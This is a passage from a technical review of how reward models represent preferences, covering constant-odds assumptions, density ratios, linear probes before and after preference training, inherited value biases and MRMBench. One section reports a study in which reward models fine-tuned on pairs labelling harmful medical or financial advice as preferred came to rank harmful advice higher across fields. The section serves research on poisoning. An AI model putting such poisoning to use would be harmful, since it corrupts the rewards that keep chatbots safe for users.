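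Limited attention is another reason to doubt constant odds. Xing's model multiplies the true difference in value between two responses by a factor for how much of it the annotator notices. An annotator may spot a wrong sum in a two-line answer and miss the same mistake in a long proof. Correctness would then multiply the odds by a large factor for the short answer and by a factor close to one for the proof, though the annotator cares about it equally in both.

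Even random mislabelling distorts the ratios. If 30% of the labels in the politeness example are flipped at random, the odds of 4, 2 and 8 to 1 shrink to 1.63, 1.31 and 1.90. The first two now multiply to 2.13 rather than 1.90, so neither constant odds nor Luce's rule holds exactly, although every majority is unchanged. Pooling annotators who disagree can break the ratios similarly. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four real preference datasets. Their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy, while the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Accuracy is a poor test of constant odds because it depends only on which response scores higher.

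### Density ratios

Suppose instead that for each prompt x, one source writes the chosen response and another independently writes the rejected one. Let p_chosen(y|x) and p_rejected(y|x) be the probabilities with which the two sources produce a response y. Someone now sees two responses, y₁ and y₂, in random order and has to work out which came from the chosen source. The log-odds that it was y₁ are

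log [ p_chosen(y₁|x) p_rejected(y₂|x) / ( p_chosen(y₂|x) p_rejected(y₁|x) ) ]

This splits into a term for y₁ minus the same term for y₂. The pairwise loss is lowest when the difference in rewards equals the true log-odds, so the optimal reward is

r*(x, y) = log [ p_chosen(y|x) / p_rejected(y|x) ] + a(x)

where a(x) is the usual undetermined constant for each prompt. Human judgement does not appear anywhere in the derivation. The reward measures how much more typical a response is of one source than of the other.

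These log-odds always satisfy Luce's rule, but constant odds requires further assumptions. It is enough that each source determines every quality independently of the other qualities, and that both sources would word a response with given qualities in the same way. The log ratio is then a sum with one term per quality. For example, suppose the chosen source is correct 80% of the time and the rejected source 50%. Correctness multiplies the odds by (0.8/0.2) / (0.5/0.5) = 4. If the chosen source also uses British spelling 90% of the time and the rejected source 50%, spelling multiplies the odds by 9. The optimal reward model would therefore prefer a wrong answer in British spelling to a correct one in American spelling with odds of 9/4 = 2.25 to 1, even if no reader cares about spelling. Trained reward models do respond to the writing style of particular language models.

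The InfoNCE loss from contrastive learning has the same optimum. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the loss and showed that the best score for an item, given its anchor or context, is proportional to p(item|context) / p(item), however many random items the loss compares it with. With one random item, this is the derivation above, with chosen items drawn from p(item|context) and rejected items from p(item). *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) stresses that InfoNCE recovers the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) writes the logarithm of this constant as a term that depends only on the context, so it corresponds to a(x), which depends only on the prompt.

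A network that learns a density ratio can still encode some information nonlinearly. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a network this way on speech, then used probes to identify which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. A linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy and a probe with one hidden layer reached 72.5%, so some of the information was present but not linearly decodable.

The implicit reward in direct preference optimisation is also a log ratio, but for a different reason. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts with a true reward and considers the chatbot that would maximise that reward while staying close to a reference model. It shows that the chatbot's implicit reward equals the true reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The argument assumes Bradley-Terry preferences but nothing about who wrote the chosen and rejected responses.

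The two-source assumption fits best when developers build the pairs, for example by taking every chosen response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model. It fits badly when one model writes both responses and an annotator picks between them. Suppose a model gives only two answers, A and B, and annotators always see one of each and prefer A 80% of the time, so the correct odds of A over B are 4 to 1. A makes up 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, so the density-ratio formula gives (0.8/0.2) / (0.2/0.8) = 16. The formula fails because the two responses in a pair are not independent, since the rejected response must be B whenever A is chosen.

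Real datasets include both kinds and much in between. Shen and colleagues describe two widely used datasets. The responses in Anthropic's HH-RLHF come from language models of the same family, while the Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs responses from Reddit. In some newer datasets, models both write and rank the responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that rejected responses may come from an earlier version of the model or from a generator designed to write bad ones. If the rejected responses are all obviously bad, the reward model may learn to recognise refusals and formatting without learning anything subtle about truth.

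### From word vectors to language models

Researchers first used probability ratios to explain linear structure in word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it. In the best-known example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, Lee and Verma, 2023) proves that a simple contrastive loss produces such patterns under a condition on how often words appear together. For each word w in the vocabulary, the condition uses the difference between w's share of the words near "king" and its share of the words near "queen". If this difference is the same multiple of the corresponding difference for "man" and "woman" for every w, the two vector differences are parallel. If the multiple is 1, they are also equally long.

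Ri and colleagues tested the condition on Wikipedia text by measuring whether the two lists of differences pointed the same way. For "prevent : preventing" and "follow : following" the cosine was 0.99, but for "monkey : infant" and "fox : cub" it was almost zero. Results for analogies are therefore mixed. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and less than 30% in a larger one. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives the analogies from a model in which each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes. It also explains why the pattern remains when researchers remove every word pair in a given analogy from the corpus.

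*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) extended this line of work to language models. The paper assumes a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty and gender, that may depend on each other. Each possible next token corresponds to one complete setting of the concepts. "King", for example, is royal and male. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the rest open, as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probability of the next token is the probability of its concepts given those already fixed.

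The language model has a vector f(d) for each context d and a vector g(c) for each token c, and it gives the token a probability proportional to e^(f(d)·g(c)). The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are therefore

f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen))

Theorem 3 in their paper assumes that these log-odds depend only on the concept that differs. In every context that leaves gender open, "king" against "queen" and "man" against "woman" must have the same log-odds, α, set by how common male and female are overall. This is the constant-odds assumption applied to next tokens, and it holds, for example, when the concepts are independent. Under this assumption, all the token differences for gender are parallel when projected onto the space spanned by those contexts' vectors.

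The theorem holds because each token difference has the same dot product, α, with every context vector in question. A vector in the space spanned by those context vectors is completely determined by its dot products with them, so all the token differences have the same projection onto that space. This is stronger than the projections being parallel. But if male and female are equally common, α is zero and so are all the projections. The theorem then doesn't identify the direction of gender, because whatever distinguishes "king" from "queen" lies outside that space.

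A more general version of the theorem shows that if a concept depends directly on n others, the projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions. A concept that interacts with one other concept could therefore need two directions, as confidence does in the preferences above.

### Gradient descent and the experiments

Exact matching of log-odds is a strong assumption, and Jiang and colleagues found that linear structure can appear without it. Their explanation concerns contexts that fix a concept. For example, if the context makes clear that the ruler is a woman, "king" should have probability zero, and the model can only approach this by making the log-odds ever larger. This is equivalent to minimizing a logistic loss on separable data, where gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction.

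Theorem 4 considers two contexts, one that fixes the concept as true and one that fixes it as false, and holds their vectors constant while gradient descent trains the token vectors. Training then solves the same small classification problem for every token pair for that concept, so the differences between the paired token vectors all converge to the same direction. Theorem 5 also trains the context vectors and shows that they align with the token differences, provided that all the vectors start out perpendicular and that vectors of the same type start with equal lengths. Both theorems cover a simplified piece of language-model training, with an exponential loss and a single concept.

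Jiang and colleagues simulated three to seven concepts with random dependencies between them, so the log-odds generally did not match. The average cosine between token differences for the same concept was still between 0.97 and 1.00. Training with Adam gave 0.91 to 1.00. The structure was weaker when many combinations of concepts never occurred. With twelve concepts and missing combinations, the cosine was 0.90 for token vectors but 0.55 for context vectors.

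They also tested LLaMA-2-7B, where token differences for the same concept were partly aligned and those for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences also aligned best with token differences for related translation concepts. The cosines were well below those in the simulations. Lee and colleagues caution that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, like the token differences for different concepts.

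Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a relationship in which a language model's hidden state linearly encodes the log-probability of each concept given the context, so it can represent uncertain concepts as well as settled ones. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) criticises a closely related theory by Park and colleagues for defining concepts through pairs of single tokens. For example, no single token makes the sentence "The earth is flat" untrue. Pairs can also be ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as gender.

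Nguyen and Leng propose finding concept directions by scaling the differences between hidden states for contrasting prompts to the same length, then averaging them. The method covers truthfulness, but it assumes that the differences scatter around one common direction, which is what Jiang and colleagues set out to explain.

The single-token problem doesn't apply to reward models, because they score whole responses, and a response can be untrue. Nor does it matter here that these theorems cover only the last layer, since the reward head acts on that layer. The number of vectors involved is a more serious difficulty.

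### A reward model has only one vector

Jiang and colleagues do not discuss reward models, and the rest of this argument is a new derivation, not a published theorem. In a language model, many context vectors constrain each difference between token vectors. A reward model has the hidden states of responses in place of the token vectors, and a single reward head w in place of all the context vectors.

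Let Δ be the change in the hidden state when we add quality i to a response and leave everything else the same. Constant odds requires

w·Δ = λ_i

for every response. This fixes the component of Δ along w, which is λ_i divided by the length of w, and leaves the other components free to differ from one response to the next. Theorem 3 is still true but has become trivial. It concludes that the projected differences are parallel, and any two vectors projected onto the same line are parallel.

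In the earlier three-dimensional example, with w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), suppose correctness instead moves the hidden state by (2, 1, 0) on the history question and by (−2, 4, 0) on the coding question. Both displacements raise the reward by exactly 2, so correctness multiplies the odds by about 7.4 on both questions, even though the displacements are perpendicular.

The same reasoning helps explain Nadaf's odd result for confidence and hedging. Given the cosines he measured between each direction and w, the cosine between the two directions could be anywhere from −0.87 to almost 1, so the directions could be nearly opposite and still share a small component along w.

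Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) analyze this freedom for language models in general in *All or None*. They prove that a model's predictions depend only on the parts of its vectors that lie in certain subspaces. The remaining parts can differ between two models that make identical predictions, so a linear pattern there need not appear in both. The dimension of these subspaces, which they call the model's effective complexity, can be as large as the hidden state's dimension when there are tens of thousands of tokens. It is at most one for a model with only two possible outputs, and also for a reward model, because its predictions depend on the hidden state only through w.

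Ordinary contrastive learning, with its changing anchor, constrains the representation more than a reward model's pairwise loss does. *The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the case where a network matches two versions of the same input, such as an image and a cropped or recoloured copy. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best representation keeps what the two versions share and discards whatever differs, provided the vectors are long enough. The reward model's loss puts no such constraint on features such as spelling.

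The gradient-descent argument doesn't carry over either. If w is fixed, the hidden states are free to move, the data are separable and training is unlimited, the pulls along w described earlier would leave the displacements for correctness and politeness pointing the same way. The model would then have one direction for "preferred" instead of a separate direction for each quality. Jiang and colleagues get a direction for each concept because each concept has its own pair of contexts. If the labels are noisy enough to keep the odds finite, the displacements stop growing once their components along w match those odds, and their other components don't change.

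An identical displacement everywhere does imply constant odds. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises linear representation as a hidden state that is a sum of vectors, one for each concept. In a reward model of this form, adding a quality always adds the same vector v, so the log-odds always change by w·v. Choices can therefore rule out a shared direction, although they can't establish one. In the confidence example, any reward model that predicts people's choices correctly must have w·Δ = 0.69 for right answers and −0.69 for wrong ones, so confidence can't move the hidden state the same way in both cases, regardless of the other components.

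### Several annotators would fix more

Suppose we know which annotator made each choice, and each annotator j has a separate reward vector w_j that acts on the same hidden states. If quality i multiplies each annotator's odds by a constant factor, which may differ between annotators, then for every response

w_j·Δ = λ_ij

The proof of Theorem 3 also applies here, with the annotators' vectors in place of the many context vectors. The projection of Δ onto the span of these vectors must therefore be the same for every response. With K linearly independent vectors, this fixes K components of Δ instead of one.

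Suppose the three-dimensional example has a second annotator, with the vector (1, 0, 0), and correctness raises both annotators' rewards by 2 on every question. The history displacement (2, 1, 0) satisfies both conditions. The coding displacement (−2, 4, 0) does not, because it lowers the second annotator's reward by 2. The two conditions fix the first two components, so any displacement that satisfies both has the form (2, 1, z), where the spelling component z can be any number.

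The argument works only if annotators differ in what they value. A thousand people with nearly identical reward vectors would in practice constrain little more than one person would, because errors in the measured odds would be larger than the differences between the vectors. The odds must also be constant for each person separately. A quality that nobody cares about stays unconstrained however many people take part. Researchers have fitted separate reward directions to individual annotators, so they can measure how many distinct directions there are. Models with several output directions, such as ArmoRM, which has 19, could provide the same kind of constraint if each objective had constant odds.

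An ordinary reward model has one output vector, but the language model it started from had one for every token in its vocabulary. Those vectors could constrain far more of the hidden state, so any separate directions for correctness and politeness may well have existed before comparison training began.

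## What comes from pretraining and what comparison training changes

A reward model starts out as a language model, so a direction in its hidden states could come from pretraining or from comparison training. To find out which, researchers can run the same responses through the network before and after comparison training, fit the same kind of linear probe to each set of hidden states, and compare accuracy on held-out pairs. Similar accuracy suggests that the language model already represented the information linearly, while higher accuracy after comparison training suggests that this training made the information easier to extract with a linear probe.

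Researchers have to test probes on the same responses before and after training because some datasets are much easier than others. The result also depends on whether they fit a new probe after training or reuse the old one. A new probe tests whether the preference is still decodable at all. The old probe can fail even if the network has lost no information, because it only tests the original direction.

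Language models contain some information about human preferences before comparison training. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear probe on a language model with no reward training picked the preferred reply in about 61% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A nonlinear classifier got about 65%.

### Preference probes before and after optimisation

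In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared pretrained language models with their preference-optimised versions. They wanted to label preference data cheaply, and a probe fitted to 500 labelled pairs can label tens of thousands more. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy before and after optimisation. In the Nectar dataset, GPT-4 ranked responses from several chatbots.

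| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 57.7 | 62.6 → 62.8 | 77.7 → 79.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5 → 61.0 | 60.2 → 62.3 | 79.0 → 80.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7 → 59.4 | 62.1 → 60.0 | 75.3 → 76.3 |

The largest change in either direction was 2.1 points, within the margin of error, whereas switching from HH-RLHF to Nectar raised accuracy by 17 points or more. The pattern across layers was also similar before and after optimisation. In Qwen on Nectar, accuracy rose steeply in the early layers, peaked around layer 15 of 28, then levelled off or fell slightly, with the optimised version a little ahead at most layers. Memorised labels are unlikely to explain the pretrained scores, since Llama 2 came out four months before Nectar and its probe still reached 78.3%.

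However, a probe that predicts preferences may be detecting something simpler. This one probably relied partly on response length, because its mistakes on Nectar tended to involve responses of different lengths. Qwen 3 0.6B also didn't use the information available to the probe when Galatolo and Beloucif asked it to judge the Nectar pairs, scoring 49.8%, which is about chance.

They suggest that the HH-RLHF probes are near the accuracy limit, because annotators on that dataset agree only about 63% of the time. But 63% is the limit only if every pair either gets a unanimous verdict or splits annotators evenly. If all pairs are equally contested, each annotator sides with the majority about 75% of the time, so a perfect predictor of the majority would score about 75%. Nath and colleagues' ordinary reward model scored 68.2% on helpful and harmless chat, so full preference training probably finds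 something that these probes miss.

Optimisation also moved the average chosen and rejected states up to 40% further apart, even though accuracy hardly changed. Unlike probe accuracy, distances depend on the scale of the coordinates. The same paper also examines PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. The average chosen and rejected states for PRISM were clearly separate in pretrained Llama 3.2 1B but much closer together in the optimised version. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment to mainstream preferences erases other people's. The dependence on scale weakens this conclusion, because the averages could move closer together without making those preferences any harder to decode.

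### Six training methods compared

Preference optimisation algorithms may not all have the same effect. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six of them to three models and fitted probes to the difference vectors of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Each pair appeared twice, once as chosen minus rejected and once with the sign reversed, and the probes were trained to distinguish the two. These are the accuracies at the best layer.

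| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.766 | 0.844 | 0.890 |
| PPO | 0.766 | 0.847 | 0.890 |
| SimPO | 0.766 | 0.846 | 0.891 |
| DPO | 0.767 | 0.803 | 0.847 |
| ORPO | 0.769 | 0.786 | 0.854 |
| GRPO | 0.818 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| KTO | 0.922 | 0.958 | 0.970 |

Two methods changed almost nothing, two made preferences harder to decode in Llama and Qwen, and two made them easier. However, the methods did not all use the same version of UltraFeedback, so the texts sometimes differed. KTO's version labels single responses as good or bad instead of pairing them, which may have made its probe's task easier. GRPO and PPO used the same version, so the gap between them is better evidence that the algorithm matters.

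The scores may also all be too high. Galatolo and Beloucif's probes reached only 60–62% for Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback. Their smaller training set could explain part of the gap, but reversed copies could also have inflated the higher scores. If one copy of a pair is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the probe has in effect been trained on the answer. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* describes this error and avoids it by splitting the data by pair.

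Probe accuracy was also only loosely related to how well the models wrote. After ORPO, Llama's score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench fell from 6.33 to 2.12, while probe accuracy fell by only six points. KTO raised probe accuracy by eleven points, but the benchmark score barely changed, at 6.31.

Both studies examined policies, the models that write responses, rather than reward models with a scalar head. Their results for the starting models also apply to reward models, because developers build reward models from the same kinds of language model. Their results on changes during training may not apply, because a policy's loss acts on the probability of every token in a response, whereas a reward model's loss acts on one hidden state and moves it along w.

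There is some evidence from reward models that the choice of training method can affect how much preference information stays decodable. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) fits the same linear probe to frozen Llama reward models that differ only in how they were trained on imperfect labels. ANCHOR, a method that preserves more of the original representation, beat the simplest method by 4.1 points on the dataset used for training and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two others. Because the comparison includes only finished reward models, it doesn't show whether any of them improved on the language model.

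### Values inherited from the language model

Pretraining also affects the rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work had tested two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

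To measure this more systematically, they used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). They tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

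The underlying language models differ in the same way, even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Like the implicit reward in direct preference optimisation, it is proportional to log(π_Llama / π_Gemma), the log ratio of the probabilities the two models give a word. They weighted this ratio by the word's average probability to keep out words that neither model would use. "Freedom" scored highest and, apart from a formatting symbol, "Love" scored lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models they tried.

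They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the data made little difference, but more data shrank the gap. Roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed it, though not for Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than Gemma did. Another group's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training included a term that preserves the model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its biases.

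Preference datasets seldom ask annotators to choose between one-word answers such as "love" and "freedom", so the pairwise loss does little to determine which should score higher, and the pretrained representation can decide it. The reward head starts out random, so it can't be the source of the bias. The head may learn a general direction for good answers, and Gemma's hidden state for "Love" may already lie further along it than its hidden state for "Freedom". This explanation is a guess, because Christian and colleagues measured only rewards and probabilities.

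### Angles can shrink while the ranking survives

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) examines how comparison training changes hidden states by giving finished reward models a second, narrow round of it. Puri and Prakash tested whether training on harmful examples from one field would make a reward model prefer harm in other fields too. They started with a Llama-based Skywork model already trained on 26 million preference pairs, then trained it on 1,000 more pairs of medical or financial advice in which the harmful answer was labeled as the chosen one. They trained a control version on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was chosen.

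They tested all the versions on the same 799 pairs of sound and harmful advice from eight fields.

| Reward model | Angle between sound and harmful states | Mean reward gap (sound minus harmful) | Pairs where harmful scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 27.6° | 37.1 | 0% |
| Politeness control | 4.0° | 3.0 | 9.5% |
| Harmful medical advice | 3.5° | −2.6 | 87.6% |
| Harmful financial advice | 4.0° | −3.6 | 97.6% |

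The angle fell sharply in every version, including the control, which still usually preferred sound advice. A Qwen-based reward model showed the same pattern. The drop was concentrated at the last token, whose hidden state the head uses to compute the reward. For states averaged over the whole response, the angle fell only from about 29° to between 22° and 24°. The vector w rotated by less than half a degree and its length stayed almost the same, although training could have changed both. Almost all of the change in what the models rewarded therefore came from changes in the hidden states.

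Such a collapse can leave a ranking unchanged because the ranking depends only on which state has the larger dot product with w. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the correct and wrong British answers to the history question had the states (2, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which are 66° apart. Adding a large shared component unrelated to correctness, (0, 0, 20), reduces the angle to 6°, but the difference vector is still (2, 1, 0) and the rewards are still 2 and 0.

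In the real models, the reward gap shrank as well. If every pair's gap had shrunk by the same factor, the ranking would not have changed. In the control, the average gap fell to about a twelfth of its size, but the standard deviation fell only from 13.3 to 2.3, so the average went from 2.8 standard deviations above zero before training to 1.3 afterwards. For a bell-shaped distribution, this would put about 9% of pairs in the wrong order, close to the measured 9.5%.

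Small differences in angle can also have a large effect on preferences. The hidden states in these models have a length of about 145, so when a state is nearly perpendicular to w, rotating it by one degree changes the reward by about 2.5 points. A gap that size gives the higher-scoring response a 92% probability of being preferred. In the Llama-based models trained on harmful advice, the average hidden state for harmful responses ended up only 1.0° to 1.4° closer to w than the average for sound responses, which was enough to reverse most of the rankings.

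Puri and Prakash attribute the compression to narrow fine-tuning in general, since it appeared whatever the content. However, much of it could be explained by a penalty they added, with a weight of 0.01, to keep rewards centred near zero. In its usual form, this penalty is the weight times the squared sum of a pair's two rewards. Sound answers in the test set initially scored about 30, so the penalty for a pair of them would be 0.01 × 60² = 36, while the preference loss for a tied pair is 0.69. The control was trained entirely on sound answers, so pushing all the rewards towards zero may have been the quickest way to lower its loss. Repeating the experiment without the penalty would show how much of the compression remains.

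Comparison training can also widen the angle. Before any reward training, sound and harmful answers were 19.0° apart in the Llama chat model and 18.9° apart in Qwen. In the Skywork reward models built from them, they were 27.6° and 31.3° apart, so the original, much larger round of reward training seems to have widened the angles. Direct preference optimisation on the harmful pairs widened the angle in the Llama chat model to between 51° and 56°, and that model also came to prefer most of the harmful answers. A change in the angle between raw states is therefore poor evidence of what a reward model has learned. Held-out probe accuracy and the reward gap are more informative.

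### Shortcuts in the preference data

A different kind of before-and-after comparison measures what a reward model learns from particular pairs. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 copies of a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on overlapping subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for five. They define memorisation as the average probability the models give to the human choice when they have trained on the pair, minus the average when they haven't. All 25 models start from the same language model, so this difference must come from comparison training.

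They did this for PRISM, where the responses come from 21 chatbots, and for a second dataset called Community, where one chatbot writes all the responses to a prompt. They then tried to predict the results from 84 features of the responses, such as length, politeness and emotion, together with information about the annotators.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain chatbots, which often matched people's choices because people liked those chatbots too. When someone preferred the response from a less popular chatbot, the reward models did much worse unless they had trained on that pair. The density-ratio argument predicts this problem.

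The reward models couldn't use that shortcut in Community, but they learned another regularity there. They did much worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these annotators' English or choice of topics, and concluded that the models were memorising a trait of the group.

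On unseen pairs, the reward models also tended to score longer, more complex responses higher, as well as those that complied with the request. They learned exceptions to these patterns mainly by memorising them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs were typically those where people chose a brief answer, sometimes a single word. Sycophancy had little effect overall.

Memorisation was also high for pairs where people strongly preferred one response, although these should be the easiest to learn from general rules. In PRISM, this may be partly because the training loss took preference strength into account. In Community, the reward models did not receive preference strength directly, but the pattern still appeared. All of these results are correlations, and five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates, but a smaller version of the experiment with a larger Llama model led to the same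 conclusions.

### What can be credited to comparison training

Comparison training creates the link between hidden states and reward, which a pretrained language model lacks. It also teaches the reward model patterns specific to the comparison dataset, such as the style of a popular chatbot. It contributes less to making preferences decodable, since probes on pretrained models predict preferences nearly as well as probes on optimised ones.

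How much comparison training adds to decodability probably depends on the data. Galatolo and Beloucif used the same 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe on frozen Qwen 3 0.6B and to fine-tune the network as a classifier. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Nectar from 75.3% to 85.5%, but lowered it on UltraFeedback from 62.1% to 57.2% and on HH-RLHF from 57.7% to 56.5%. Reward models usually learn from far more than 500 pairs, so they may gain more.

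These experiments don't show whether correctness or politeness had its own direction before comparison training, because their probes predict overall preference. A direct test would fit a probe for each quality on a language model, then apply the probes unchanged to the reward model trained from it. If they still worked, the directions would predate comparison training. Training would have kept the information but changed the directions representing it if only probes fitted to the reward model worked.

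## Decoding qualities such as helpfulness and correctness with linear probes

Linear probes can predict labels other than overall preference. If people have rated responses separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, a probe can test whether each quality is linearly decodable from a reward model's hidden state. Several studies have done this and report high scores. But a probe can also score well because one class is much more common than the other, or because the model itself computed the label.

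### Six qualities in MRMBench

Huo and colleagues built MRMBench, a benchmark of probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grades responses by how much harm they could do. Labels for the other five qualities come from HelpSteer, where people rated each response from 0 to 4 on each quality. The easy version of the benchmark merges the grades into two classes, so a response with a 3 or 4 for correctness counts as correct. The hard version has three classes. For each quality, the researchers froze the reward model and trained one linear layer on the last hidden state in a single pass through 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. They then tested the layer on about 1,000 other responses.

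The table gives percentage accuracies on the easy version for some of the models.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 |
| Reward model on OpenLLaMA 3B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.7 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
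| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models encode these qualities, though no model does best on all six. However, most of the scores may be no better than always guessing the same class. RM-Gemma-2B and the OpenLLaMA reward model differ in size and base model, yet their scores agree to within 0.2 points on every quality. UltraRM-13B has almost the same six scores, but shifted to different columns. Most likely, the probes for all three models always choose the more common class. A score of 90.9% for complexity would then mean only that about 91% of the test responses count as basic.

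If so, no reward model beats a constant guess by more than 0.3 percentage points on coherence, complexity or verbosity. The best scores for helpfulness and correctness, 75.3% and 77.2%, are about three points above a constant guess. Harmlessness is the only clearly decodable quality, at up to 90.9% against 54.5% for a constant guess.

Despite this result, the hidden states may still encode the other qualities. Only 58% of the training responses count as helpful, and apparently 72% of the test responses do, so a probe could learn real information about helpfulness and still be less accurate than always guessing "helpful". Weighting both classes equally when measuring accuracy would settle the question. The probes may also be undertrained, since one pass is only about 77 to 115 small updates.

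The hard version casts more doubt on the probes. Several reward models score between 18% and 22% on coherence, well below the 33% expected from random guessing. The "coherent" class is the same in both versions, so always predicting it should still score about 73%. These probes seem to default to a wrong class. The best score on correctness is 52.3%.

MRMBench also provides little evidence about what comparison training adds. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averages 79.6% over the six qualities and its baseline averages 75.2%, but Huo and colleagues describe the baselines as trained on preference data in one place and as not trained on it in another.

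### Do probe scores predict better chatbots?

Huo and colleagues also checked whether reward models with higher probe scores produce better chatbots. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models and five dataset sizes, ranging from 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs. They then used each reward model to train the same chatbot by reinforcement learning. For every quality, the probe score on the hard version correlated above 0.8 with how often the trained chatbot beat the original on that quality.

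The average probe score on MRMBench had a correlation of 0.89 with the overall win rate. The correlation was lower for two benchmarks that count correctly ranked pairs, at 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench. With ten reward models, the 95% intervals are about 0.59 to 0.97 for MRMBench and 0.29 to 0.95 for RM-Bench, so the difference between these two could easily be due to chance.

The ten reward models also differ mainly in size and amount of training data, and any two things that improve with more data will be correlated. Huo and colleagues don't report whether the correctness probe predicts a chatbot's correctness better than it predicts coherence, a comparison that would be more informative.

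Their second method, inference-time probing, uses no classifier. For each quality, it averages the hidden states of the labelled responses in each class, then measures the distance from a new response's hidden state to these averages, called centroids. Huo and colleagues interpret a short distance to the harmlessness centroids as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. During reinforcement learning, they discarded every response whose state was more than 140 units from every centroid, because they considered its reward unreliable. The chatbot's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, whereas discarding the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%.

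The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show what the reward relies on, because the distance to a centroid depends on every coordinate of the hidden state, while the reward depends on only one direction. A question about pipe bombs probably lands near the harmlessness centroids because the harmlessness dataset contains many such questions. Huo and colleagues also tried one centroid per quality, which ignores the labels, and got a win rate of 63.0%, compared with 63.5% for two. The method probably works by detecting responses unlike any in the labelled data, for which the reward model's scores are less trustworthy.

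### A reward model made of five probes

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, use probes to compute the reward itself, whereas MRMBench uses them only to evaluate a reward model. They first trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as ordinary reward models on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze the networks and fitted five linear probes, one each for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The new reward is the average of the five outputs.

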